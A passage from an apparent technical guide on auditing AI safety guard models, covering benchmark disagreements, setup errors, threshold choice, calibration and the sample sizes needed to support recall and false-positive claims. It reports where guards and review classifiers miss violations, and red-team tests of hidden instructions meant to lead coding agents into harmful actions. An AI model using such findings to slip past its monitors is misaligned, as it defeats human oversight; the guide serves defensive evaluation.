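| 0.6 | 32.0 | 89.8 | 43.1 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| 0.7 | 24.4 | 92.3 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 48.4 |

Qwen3Guard flags about 53,000 texts in every row. As the cutoff rises, only the texts with the highest toxicity scores are still labelled unsafe, and the guard catches a larger share of them. Precision falls because more of its flags count as false positives. The false-positive rate implied by these figures rises from about 25% to 58%.

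Harsh and colleagues justify a cutoff of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their full results it peaks elsewhere for 11 of the 14 guards. Even if it did peak there, the argument would be circular, because the labels should follow from what the policy forbids, not from where the guards under test do best. Their claim that the rankings are stable is true of the top three by recall, apart from a tie at 0.7, but not of the rankings by F1, where Qwen3Guard is first at a cutoff of 0.3 and tenth at 0.7.

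### Which policy did gpt-oss-safeguard receive?

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is the hardest to interpret, because a policy-conditioned guard's verdicts should depend on the policy it is given. Harsh and colleagues state that they used "NIST category-specific policy prompts", but they do not print the prompts or explain whether the guard judged each text under one policy or all eight. Readers cannot recover the prompts from NIST's framework, because the team wrote the eight subcategories itself.

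Without the policy text, an auditor can't tell whether a guard misapplied the rules or correctly applied different ones. For example, if the violence policy forbade only requests for help in hurting someone, the guard would be right to pass an angry snippet from a web page, however toxic Perspective rated its language.

The same model had an F1 of 79.9% in OpenAI's test on ToxicChat, where OpenAI, its maker, wrote the policy, against 38.0% in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. The texts and labels also differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the policy alone. The results by source suggest that labels matter a great deal, because the guard caught 81% of the HarmBench texts and 83% of the StrongREJECT texts but only 20% of the unsafe texts in RealToxicityPrompts.

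Its 36% recall on BeaverTails is more troubling. People labelled those texts, so the misses cannot be due to Perspective, though they could still be due to an unsuitable policy. An auditor should rerun the guard on BeaverTails with a published policy before concluding either that the guard misses most harmful content or that the benchmark was an unfair test.

### Why other benchmarks rank guards differently

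GuardBench, which Bassani and Sanchez introduced in 2024, was an early attempt at a common test. It combined 40 data sets and compared 13 models, which Harsh and colleagues describe as mainly Llama Guard variants and older moderation classifiers. Bassani and Sanchez acknowledged that there was no generally accepted list of what counts as unsafe. Combining 40 data sets makes a result less dependent on any one of them, but the average still mixes labels that may contradict one another.

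A guard model's score can vary widely between test sets. ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard from Google, has an F1 of 77% on GuardBench's English prompts, 59% on the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, and 0% on the finance texts that Kang and colleagues generated. Much of the finance material may be outside what Google built the model to detect, because Google advertises only four categories of harm for it.

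The ranking of guards can also reverse within a single benchmark. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on finance (an F1 of 65% versus 50%) but lower on social-media messages (50% versus 61%). Operators should therefore check results on texts like their own before looking at an overall ranking.

The 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The firm's partner, NVIDIA, had a stake in the ranking because several of its guards were tested, including the one described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently, and it publishes all the prompts it used, so others can rerun the public models.

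Four of the guards in the Artificial Analysis benchmark also appear in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues: Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard. The two benchmarks can rank them differently even if both teams ran them correctly, because Artificial Analysis ranks by average F1, which penalises a guard for flagging too much, while Harsh and colleagues rank by recall. Switching from recall to average F1 on Harsh and colleagues' data would be enough to put the Nemotron guard ahead of Qwen3Guard.

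The mix of texts differs too. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, so false positives lower F1 more there than on a balanced set. Artificial Analysis gives each of its three sets equal weight, so the 450 prompts in XSTest affect the average as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. Guards that block harmless prompts because of alarming words therefore lose more points than they would if every prompt counted equally.

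The policies may matter most for gpt-oss-safeguard. The broad policy that Artificial Analysis supplied forbids both requests for harmful help and messages that contain harmful content. It permits sensitive topics in education, news and fiction, and gives a love scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content. It does not list profanity. Under this policy, the guard should pass many texts that Harsh and colleagues count as unsafe, so the same behaviour could score well on one benchmark and poorly on the other.

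A published policy may still not match the labels. Artificial Analysis used the same policy text for all three test sets, but the people who labelled them had not worked from it. It ran two of the older NVIDIA guards with NVIDIA's own templates, which list 22 or 23 harm categories, including profanity. Because it ran each guard as its maker documents, the guards did not all apply the same policy, and the scores for gpt-oss-safeguard depend partly on how well Artificial Analysis wrote its policy.

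Mozilla.ai's software library for running guards treats two scores as comparable only if they share a set of conditions, including the data set revision, according to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*. If an auditor also required the same policy text and label source, almost none of the scores in this section could be compared across benchmarks.

### The word-count baseline

Before using a test set, an auditor should check whether it can be solved without understanding the messages. The simplest check is to test a model that counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Its score for a message is b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …, where n₁ is the number of times the first word in its vocabulary appears, w₁ is a weight learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. Such a model gives "The doctor told me to stop, not to continue" and "The doctor told me to continue, not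 to stop" the same score.

The auditor trains the word counter on four-fifths of the items, scores the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every item has a score from a model that was not trained on it. Both members of a pair have to stay in the same fifth. The auditor then calculates AUROC for the word counter and the guard on the same items.

If the word counter reaches 0.93 and the guard reaches 0.95, the guard's score is not evidence that it understands the messages, even if it does, because counting words was nearly enough. If the word counter is close to 0.5 and the guard reaches 0.95, the guard must be using something other than individual words. That could be another giveaway, such as length or punctuation, which the auditor can test for with equally simple models.

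When a word-count baseline scores well, the words with the largest weights can also help the auditor find the fault in the test set. They may be names of topics or stock phrases from a text generator. The auditor can then add acceptable messages that contain the same words, or rewrite the violating ones. Word counts can solve several published tests of whether guards follow supplied rules, as a later section explains.

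Small trained classifiers are a useful second baseline. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compared guards on public sets of prompts written to get past safeguards. Classifiers built on small, older language models such as BERT and GPT-2 did better than some much more expensive guards, including on data sets that were new to them. These classifiers use word order, so their success does not mean that word counts alone would work on the same sets. If a vendor's large guard cannot beat them on the operator's own test set, the vendor has not shown that the extra cost brings any benefit.

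## Running the guard and setting its threshold

Once the prompts are labeled, the auditor of the health chatbot can run the guard on them. Mistakes in running it can make a good guard look faulty or hide a bad guard's failures. Even with a correct setup, a guard that ranks the operator's messages well can miss most violations if its threshold is wrong for those messages.

### Errors in the auditor's own setup

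| Setup error | How it distorts the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong template | The guard receives instructions in a form its training did not include | Compare the exact text sent with the vendor's example, and reproduce a few published verdicts |
| Text in the wrong slot | The guard judges the prompt when the auditor means the reply, or the reverse | Run clear cases in which only the prompt, or only the reply, breaks the policy |
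| Truncated input | Software cuts off the end of a long text, and perhaps the violation with it | Count tokens after filling in the template, and run a long text with an obvious violation at the end |
| Misread output | A program that searches for "safe" also finds it inside "unsafe", or treats a high score as safe when it means unsafe | Read 50 raw outputs next to the verdicts the program extracted |
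| Dropped errors | Failed items disappear from the totals | Confirm that flagged, passed and failed items add up to the number sent |
| Sampling noise | The guard chooses its words partly at random, so verdicts vary between runs | Turn sampling off, or run some items five times and count the verdicts that change |

The template's effect varies greatly between guards. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young ran five guards with seven templates, six written for particular guards and one generic. Each combination classified the same 1,445 prompts, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

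| Guard | With its own template | Lowest of seven | Highest of seven | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

None of the guards did best with its own template. The auditor should still use the template that the claim specifies, because trying seven on the test set and reporting the best result would overstate the guard's accuracy. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied little between templates, which Young takes as a sign that it has learned what harm is and not just the structure of its prompts. That may be so, but accuracy at a single threshold is weak evidence for it, because a new template may just make a guard more likely to flag any prompt, harmful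 or not. In this test, 935 of the 1,445 prompts should have been refused, so a program that flagged every prompt would score 64.7%, which is higher than ShieldGemma's score with its own template and every score for Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron.

It can matter as much whether the text goes in the slot where the guard's template expects a user's prompt or the one where it expects an assistant's reply. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran guards on OmniCompliance, a set of regulatory cases that each pair a rule with a scenario. Moving the scenario from the prompt slot to the reply slot raised WildGuard's AUROC from 0.785 to 0.875, and on a separate set of medical cases from 0.599 to 0.967. Three other guards gained between 0.015 and 0.060 on OmniCompliance. An earlier draft of the paper used the prompt slot and so understated the performance of three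 of the four guards.

On two other sets, the labels recorded whether a reply had complied with a harmful request, but the template had WildGuard classify the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.331 on one and 0.255 on the other, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An auditor who gets a figure far below 0.5 should check that the guard is classifying the part of the exchange that the labels describe, and that the score isn't reversed, before concluding that the guard performs poorly.

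Sadhu and colleagues use the slot, prompt or reply, where each guard scores higher, which is reasonable when a case is neither a real prompt nor a real reply. The health chatbot's vendor made a claim about users' prompts, so the prompt slot is the right one for testing that claim, even if the guard scores lower in it.

A guard may judge the wrong text even when the auditor has filled in the template correctly. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked guards to judge the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and replies. Because this error is a fault in the guard, it belongs in the audit's findings.

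Truncation is a particular risk with policy-conditioned guards, because the policy takes up part of the context window. Sadhu and colleagues ran one such guard, Latent Policy Guard, on Hoover and colleagues' 543 conversations with custom rules. Its AUROC was 0.913 without a policy and 0.681 with the correct one. Sadhu and colleagues think the policy mostly pushed useful parts of the conversation out of the guard's 1,024-token window. An auditor who saw only the lower figure might wrongly conclude that the guard was bad at recognising violations.

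A parser can fail to extract a verdict from many of a guard's outputs, as happened with 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs in Young's template test. Some guards in the wider study answered the user's request instead of classifying it, and a keyword search of such an answer may find a verdict that the guard never gave.

How the auditor counts unreadable outputs can determine the result. Suppose a guard receives 1,000 violating prompts, flags 800, passes 50 and returns 150 unreadable outputs. Its recall is 94% if the auditor drops the unreadable outputs, 80% if they count as passes and 95% if they count as flags. The auditor should count them as passes if the operator's software lets those messages through, and as flags if it blocks them.

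The scoring program can also drop results. Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their detector had to beat a group of simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 areas of regulation. They first counted 13. Then they found that a filter on file or variable names had silently removed the strongest baseline, and that a rounding error had decided the outcome in one area. The corrected count was 11, so the detector failed the test.

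Young ran each prompt once, sampling at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. For the five guards in the table, each guard's accuracy with its own template differs from the study's main results by 0.1 to 0.8 points. If both runs used the same templates, those differences are noise, and much of Qwen3Guard's 1.0-point range could be too.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

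At its shipped threshold, Qwen3Guard 8B flagged only 8.1% of the violating cases in OmniCompliance and 0.2% of the compliant ones, even though its AUROC was 0.908.

The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every violation scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every acceptable message scores below 0.2, AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches nothing. Qwen3Guard is trained to detect harmful content, so it probably gives a low score to a company that keeps personal data for too long, even if it gives a lower one to a company that deletes the data on time.

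Sadhu and colleagues then used labelled cases to choose a new threshold for each guard, without changing the model itself. With ten labelled pairs, Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 0.158 to 0.766, and with all the calibration data it reached 0.804. Their summary table lists 0.804 as the ten-pair result, but the detailed table shows that it needed the full data.

Some guards still performed poorly with a new threshold. Half of the cases are violations, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Llama Guard 3 1B reached only 0.58, even with its threshold refitted on the full data. Qwen3Guard would not come close to meeting limits like those in the health chatbot's claim. It had to flag about 40% of the compliant cases to catch 95% of the violations, and it caught 70% of the violations when it could flag only 10% of the compliant cases.

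A compliance claim is about the guard's verdicts, so the auditor has to test it at the threshold the operator will use. If the guard fails, its AUROC helps explain why. If the AUROC is high, the vendor may be able to fix the guard by moving the threshold, and the auditor should then test the new setting from scratch. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, moving the threshold won't help.

The usual default threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. A benchmark that scores these guards at 0.5 may therefore understate how well they can perform, although it correctly describes their performance for an operator who keeps the default.

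Some guards give so few intermediate scores that there is little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard for images and text that reasons before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Presumably the reasoning determines the label before the guard writes it. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Before agreeing to a claim that names a threshold, an auditor should plot the guard's scores to see whether any fall between zero and one.

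### Whether the guard's confidence matches its accuracy

Operators often treat a guard's score as a probability. For example, they may accept the guard's verdict when its confidence is at least 90% and send all other messages to a reviewer. This works only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Most generative guards do not output a confidence score, so the auditor has to calculate it. If u and s are the model's logits (raw scores) for the words "unsafe" and "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ). The guard's confidence is the probability of the more likely label, so it is at least 50%.

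Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The auditor sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of 1,000 verdicts.

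| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 7.0 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 9.5 |

This guard is overconfident in every bin. If it had been right 90% of the time in the middle bin, it would have been underconfident there, but ECE would still be 9.5%. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore splits calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. An auditor can approximate this by keeping the sign of each gap.

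Whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident matters because the two faults have different consequences. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confident mistake can let harm through without review, while correct verdicts with low confidence fill up the review queue.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found early evidence of overconfidence. For guards such as Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most verdicts had a confidence above 90%. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across test sets. The original Llama Guard had the highest average, at 28.5%.

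Liu and colleagues also gave the guards a prompt consisting of a single space. WildGuard assigned a 99.5% probability to "safe". One version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard assigned only 29.4%, so it would have flagged the blank message. This test takes little effort and shows whether a guard is biased toward "safe" or "unsafe" when there is no content to classify.

The problem persists in newer guards. In 2026, Lek and colleagues measured 13 guards on seven test sets. One was their own LLaDA-Guard, which estimates whether a text is more likely under the label "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives ECE in per cent for five of the guards. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

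| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | PHTest | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 4.0 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 8.0 | 20.6 | 23.8 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 13.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 38.5 | 27.3 | 65.4 | 25.8 |

Lek and colleagues emphasise LLaDA-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard, but its lead over the much older Llama Guard 3 is less than a point. The figures also depend on how a team measures them. For WildGuard, Liu and colleagues reported 33.8% on OpenAI's set and 19.8% on ToxicChat, far above the 20.6% and 8.0% that Lek and colleagues report. Differences in templates, binning or how each team extracted the probabilities could all contribute, so an audit report should state these choices.

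Lek and colleagues also measured the overconfident error rate, the share of all items on which the guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. In the invented example above, 12% of the 700 most confident verdicts are wrong, which makes 84 errors in 1,000 items, a rate of 8.4%. They published their results only as a plot, in which LLaDA-Guard has a low rate and Qwen3Guard a substantially higher one. For an operator who sends uncertain cases to reviewers, this rate is more useful than ECE because it counts the mistakes that no reviewer will see.

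Calibration can get much worse when the input has an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues tested guards on logs of AI agents using tools and on conversations with custom policies. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these formats. Pham and colleagues were promoting their own guard, but their result is consistent with the variation in the other two studies.

Operators usually correct miscalibration with temperature scaling. They divide both logits by a number T, chosen on labelled data, and a T above 1 lowers the guard's confidence. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a guard that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%.

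A temperature chosen on one dataset may not improve calibration much on others. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature T on XSTest, where it cut Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 20.5% to 9.4%. Across all seven prompt sets, the same T lowered the average ECE only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Temperature scaling also worsened the calibration of MD-Judge, a guard that classifies replies.

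### Choosing a threshold on one set and testing it on another

A threshold chosen to work well on the development set will usually do a little worse on new messages, because it partly fits chance features of that set. Auditors can only tell whether the threshold works by testing it on the private test set.

For the health chatbot, suppose the development set has 2,000 ordinary health questions and 400 violating prompts. The vendor sorts the scores of the ordinary questions and finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than 20 of them, which is the 1% limit. It then counts the violating prompts caught at that threshold. If there are fewer than 380, the required 95%, no threshold meets both limits on this set, because a lower one would flag too many ordinary questions and a higher one would catch no more violating prompts.

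If the guard meets both limits, the vendor fixes the threshold and the auditor runs the guard on the test set once. The vendor would be wise to leave some margin, because a threshold that flags exactly 1% of the development questions has roughly an even chance of flagging more than 1% of a new sample.

*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own security detector, uses a similar procedure. It picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those with at most 1% false positives, scoring each item with a model that was not trained on it. It applies that threshold to every data set, then reports how widely the thresholds would vary if each were set to give 1% false positives on a single source. An auditor could do the same for English and Spanish, because a shared threshold may flag too many questions in one language and miss too many violations in the other.

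The development messages need to resemble the operator's own. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for image-and-text classifiers to give 5% false positives on one benchmark's training data. The false-positive rate was about 6% on that benchmark's test data, but between 16.2% and 17.4% on a different benchmark. Calibrating the scores first did not help, with rates of 17.4% and 19.5%.

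After an update to the main model, a threshold can stop giving the intended false-positive rate even if the messages stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which take the main model's internal activations as input. They set each probe's threshold to give 1% false positives, then updated the main model without changing the probe or its threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking only AUROC would have missed the problem.

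Shire and Kim repaired this without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. This restored the false-positive rate in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase. The adjustment does not show how many violations the guard now catches, so the operator also needs to keep a set of labelled violating prompts and run them through the guard after each update.

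## How many test cases a claim needs

A guard that falls short of its vendor's claim can still pass a small test by luck. For the health chatbot, the auditor needs enough violating prompts to show at least 95% recall and enough ordinary questions to show at most 1% false positives.

### Tests with no failures

A guard that misses a share p of violating prompts catches all n prompts in a random, independent sample of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If recall is exactly 95%, p is 0.05, and the chance of no miss is 5.1% with 58 prompts and 4.8% with 59. An auditor who runs 59 such prompts and sees no miss can therefore claim at least 95% recall with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a guard with recall below 95% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, not that the tested guard has a 95% chance of having at least 95% recall.

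The same calculation for false positives uses p = 0.01. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, the auditor needs 299 ordinary questions, none of them flagged.

When n test cases produce no failures, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For example, The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were an independent random sample, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

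### Tests that allow some failures

A test that allows no failures rejects many good guards. A guard with 98% recall, well above the claim, has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 prompts. If the auditor uses more prompts, the test can allow some misses.

The calculation uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval. If the guard fails on k of n cases, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

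Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. Setting k = 0 gives the formula for a test with no failures. The guard passes if the upper limit is no higher than the claimed rate, which gives the following sample sizes.

| Failures allowed | Violating prompts needed to show 95% recall | Ordinary questions needed to show at most 1% false positives | Chance that a guard with 98% recall passes the recall test |
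|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 92% |

A guard with 95% recall has at most a 5% chance of passing each of the recall tests, so the larger tests are not more lenient. They make a good guard less likely to fail and allow for some labelling errors. A sound guard could fail the 299-question test by flagging a single violating prompt that labellers had mistakenly put among the ordinary questions.

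To support a claim of 95% recall, the guard has to score above 95% in the test. Out of 400 violating prompts it may miss at most 12, which is a recall of 97%. If it misses 20, its measured recall is 95%, but the upper limit on its miss rate is 7.2%, which is more than the 5% the claim allows.

The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose they plan for 59 prompts, see one miss, and add 34 more to reach the 93 at which one miss is acceptable. A guard with 95% recall then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%.

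Published intervals are often two-sided, which means they allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports intervals of this kind. Human raters found 13 failures to meet a minimum safety standard in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with an exact interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. For one of the models, Claude, they found 3 failures in 90 cases. The rate is almost the same, at 3.3%, but the interval is wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%.

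The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval has zero width when a model gets everything right, so five prompts with no miss would appear to prove perfect recall. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that also works in small samples, or a Bayesian interval, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. The extra width is useful for a pass rule, though, because it guarantees that a guard below the limit passes at most 5% of the time.

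### Repeated and related cases

The formulas above assume that the cases are independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test where this assumption makes a large difference. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs code, and in auto mode a classifier reviews its actions in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned a firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in material the agent reads could lead it into harmful actions. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

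The upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% if the attempts on one model count as 720 independent cases, and 4.1% if they count as 72. The second figure is safer for a claim about new scenarios, because running a scenario ten times shows whether the agent behaves consistently in it but adds little information about untested scenarios.

The usual way to express this is an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results from two runs of the same scenario. The effective size is 720 if ρ is 0 and 72 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the effective size is about 131 and the upper limit is about 2.3%. But the auditor can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because such a test can't show whether failures cluster in a few scenarios. Even an effective size of 72 may be too high if several scenarios are variations on one idea.

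The problem also affects tests with failures. Attackers succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, a rival product with its own automatic review. If all the attempts are independent, the exact two-sided interval is 4.2% to 7.8%. But the 42 successes could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios, which would give an interval of 2.3% to 15.5%.

The result of zero successful attacks is also weak evidence of how well the classifier itself works. When Anthropic removed the check, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, because the models nearly always ignored the hidden instructions. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time even if the check did nothing. In tests of its own decisions, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands in a study with paid testers and 7% of a set of synthetic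 attacks from the firm Apollo Research.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed protocol for evaluating AI systems, handles a similar choice well. Its evaluator made no false detections in 20 components, or in 54 if the components are divided more finely, which puts the upper limit on the false-detection rate at 13.9% or 5.4%. The paper bases its safety verdict on the 20 components and a 20% tolerance set beforehand, and treats the more favorable count of 54 as descriptive.

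In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how much related questions reduce the precision of larger tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, about three times as large, so the test is only as precise as one with roughly 1,030 independent questions. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions in several languages, 2,500 items in all, and by the same calculation it is as precise as a test with about 700 independent questions. Similarly, 59 self-harm prompts and their Spanish translations are not 118 independent cases.

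Auditors can account for clusters by resampling whole clusters. A cluster is a group of related items, such as all runs of one scenario, all translations of one prompt, or both members of a matched pair. With 72 clusters, a program draws 72 at random with replacement, keeps every item in each one it draws, and calculates the failure rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the rates is the 95% confidence interval. If the original sample has no failures, every resample has a rate of zero, so the auditor should instead use the exact bound with the number of clusters as n. Resampling can also be unreliable with few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with up to 100 clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

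More clusters, and more varied ones, are better than more repeats. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly recommends diverse items to support broader conclusions, although it does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards.

### Comparing two guards

An operator choosing between two guards should run both on the same prompts and apply McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that exactly one guard gets right. If the guards are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these prompts. With b prompts that only guard A gets right and c that only guard B gets right, the test statistic is z = (b − c) / √(b + c), and a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

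Suppose guard A catches 384 of 400 violating prompts and guard B catches 376. The recalls are 96% and 94%, and a test that treats them as coming from separate samples gives a p-value of 0.19. This is the probability of a difference at least as large if the guards were equally good. The paired result depends on how much their misses overlap:

| | Only A catches | Only B catches | Both miss | z | p-value |
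|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same misses | 12 | 4 | 12 | 2.00 | 0.046 |
| Entirely different misses | 24 | 16 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.21 |

With few disagreements, the version of the test matters too. For a 12-to-4 split, the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives a p-value of 0.077 instead of 0.046. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against the exact version because it misses too many real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value and gives 0.049 here. In 9,595 simulated situations, the mid-p version never exceeded the intended 5% rate of false alarms. But *evalci*, a software library that Chandrahas (2026) wrote for comparing language models, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.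 Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same 16 disagreements, so they should choose the version before the test.

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so z is about 28 and the version of the test makes no difference. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so the results may not be independent. A small set of commands would be much weaker evidence about the classifier.

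Paired comparisons can also detect differences that are not apparent from separate intervals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports accuracy intervals of 83.4% to 87.1% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 80.8% to 84.8% for WildGuard. These intervals overlap, but the reported paired p-value is below 0.001.

### Many comparisons, categories and languages

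With ten guards, Young had 45 pairs to compare. If all ten were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be about 90%. Young applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each difference needed a p-value below 0.0011 to count as significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more of the real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more permissive because it limits only the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It is better suited to searching for weak spots than to serving as a pass rule.

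Chandrahas applied Holm's method to a published ranking of nine language models on 14,042 exam questions. After correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each 1.3 percentage points or less. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and a paired test on the individual answers might have found more of the gaps significant. In small samples, even much larger differences may not be significant. In *PresenceBench*, one set of instructions led to 6 safety failures in 72 cases and another to 1 in 72, a difference that was not significant before Holm's correction (p = 0.116) or after it (p = 0.579).

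The health chatbot's claim has four limits, one for recall and one for false positives in each of two languages. If the guard must meet all four, the auditor does not need to correct for multiple tests, because a guard that violates a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test of that limit. However, requiring all four passes makes a good guard more likely to fail. A guard with 98% recall and 0.4% false positives in both languages has about a 92% chance of passing each of the larger tests in the table of sample sizes, but only about a 72% chance of passing all four. The auditor does need a correction if the vendor may test many categories and advertise only those in which the guard passed.

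Each harm category and language in the claim needs its own sample, because a pooled result can hide a failure. Suppose the auditor uses 300 English and 36 Spanish violating prompts, and the guard misses ten, all Spanish. The guard passes the pooled test with 97% recall, although its recall in Spanish is 72%. The claim requires at least 59 violating prompts and 299 ordinary questions in each language, or 118 and 598 in total. Published tests often have far fewer prompts per category. Young's set of 1,445 prompts includes ten about mental-health crises, and a guard that judged all ten correctly could still have an error rate of 26% on such messages.

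### People who search for failures

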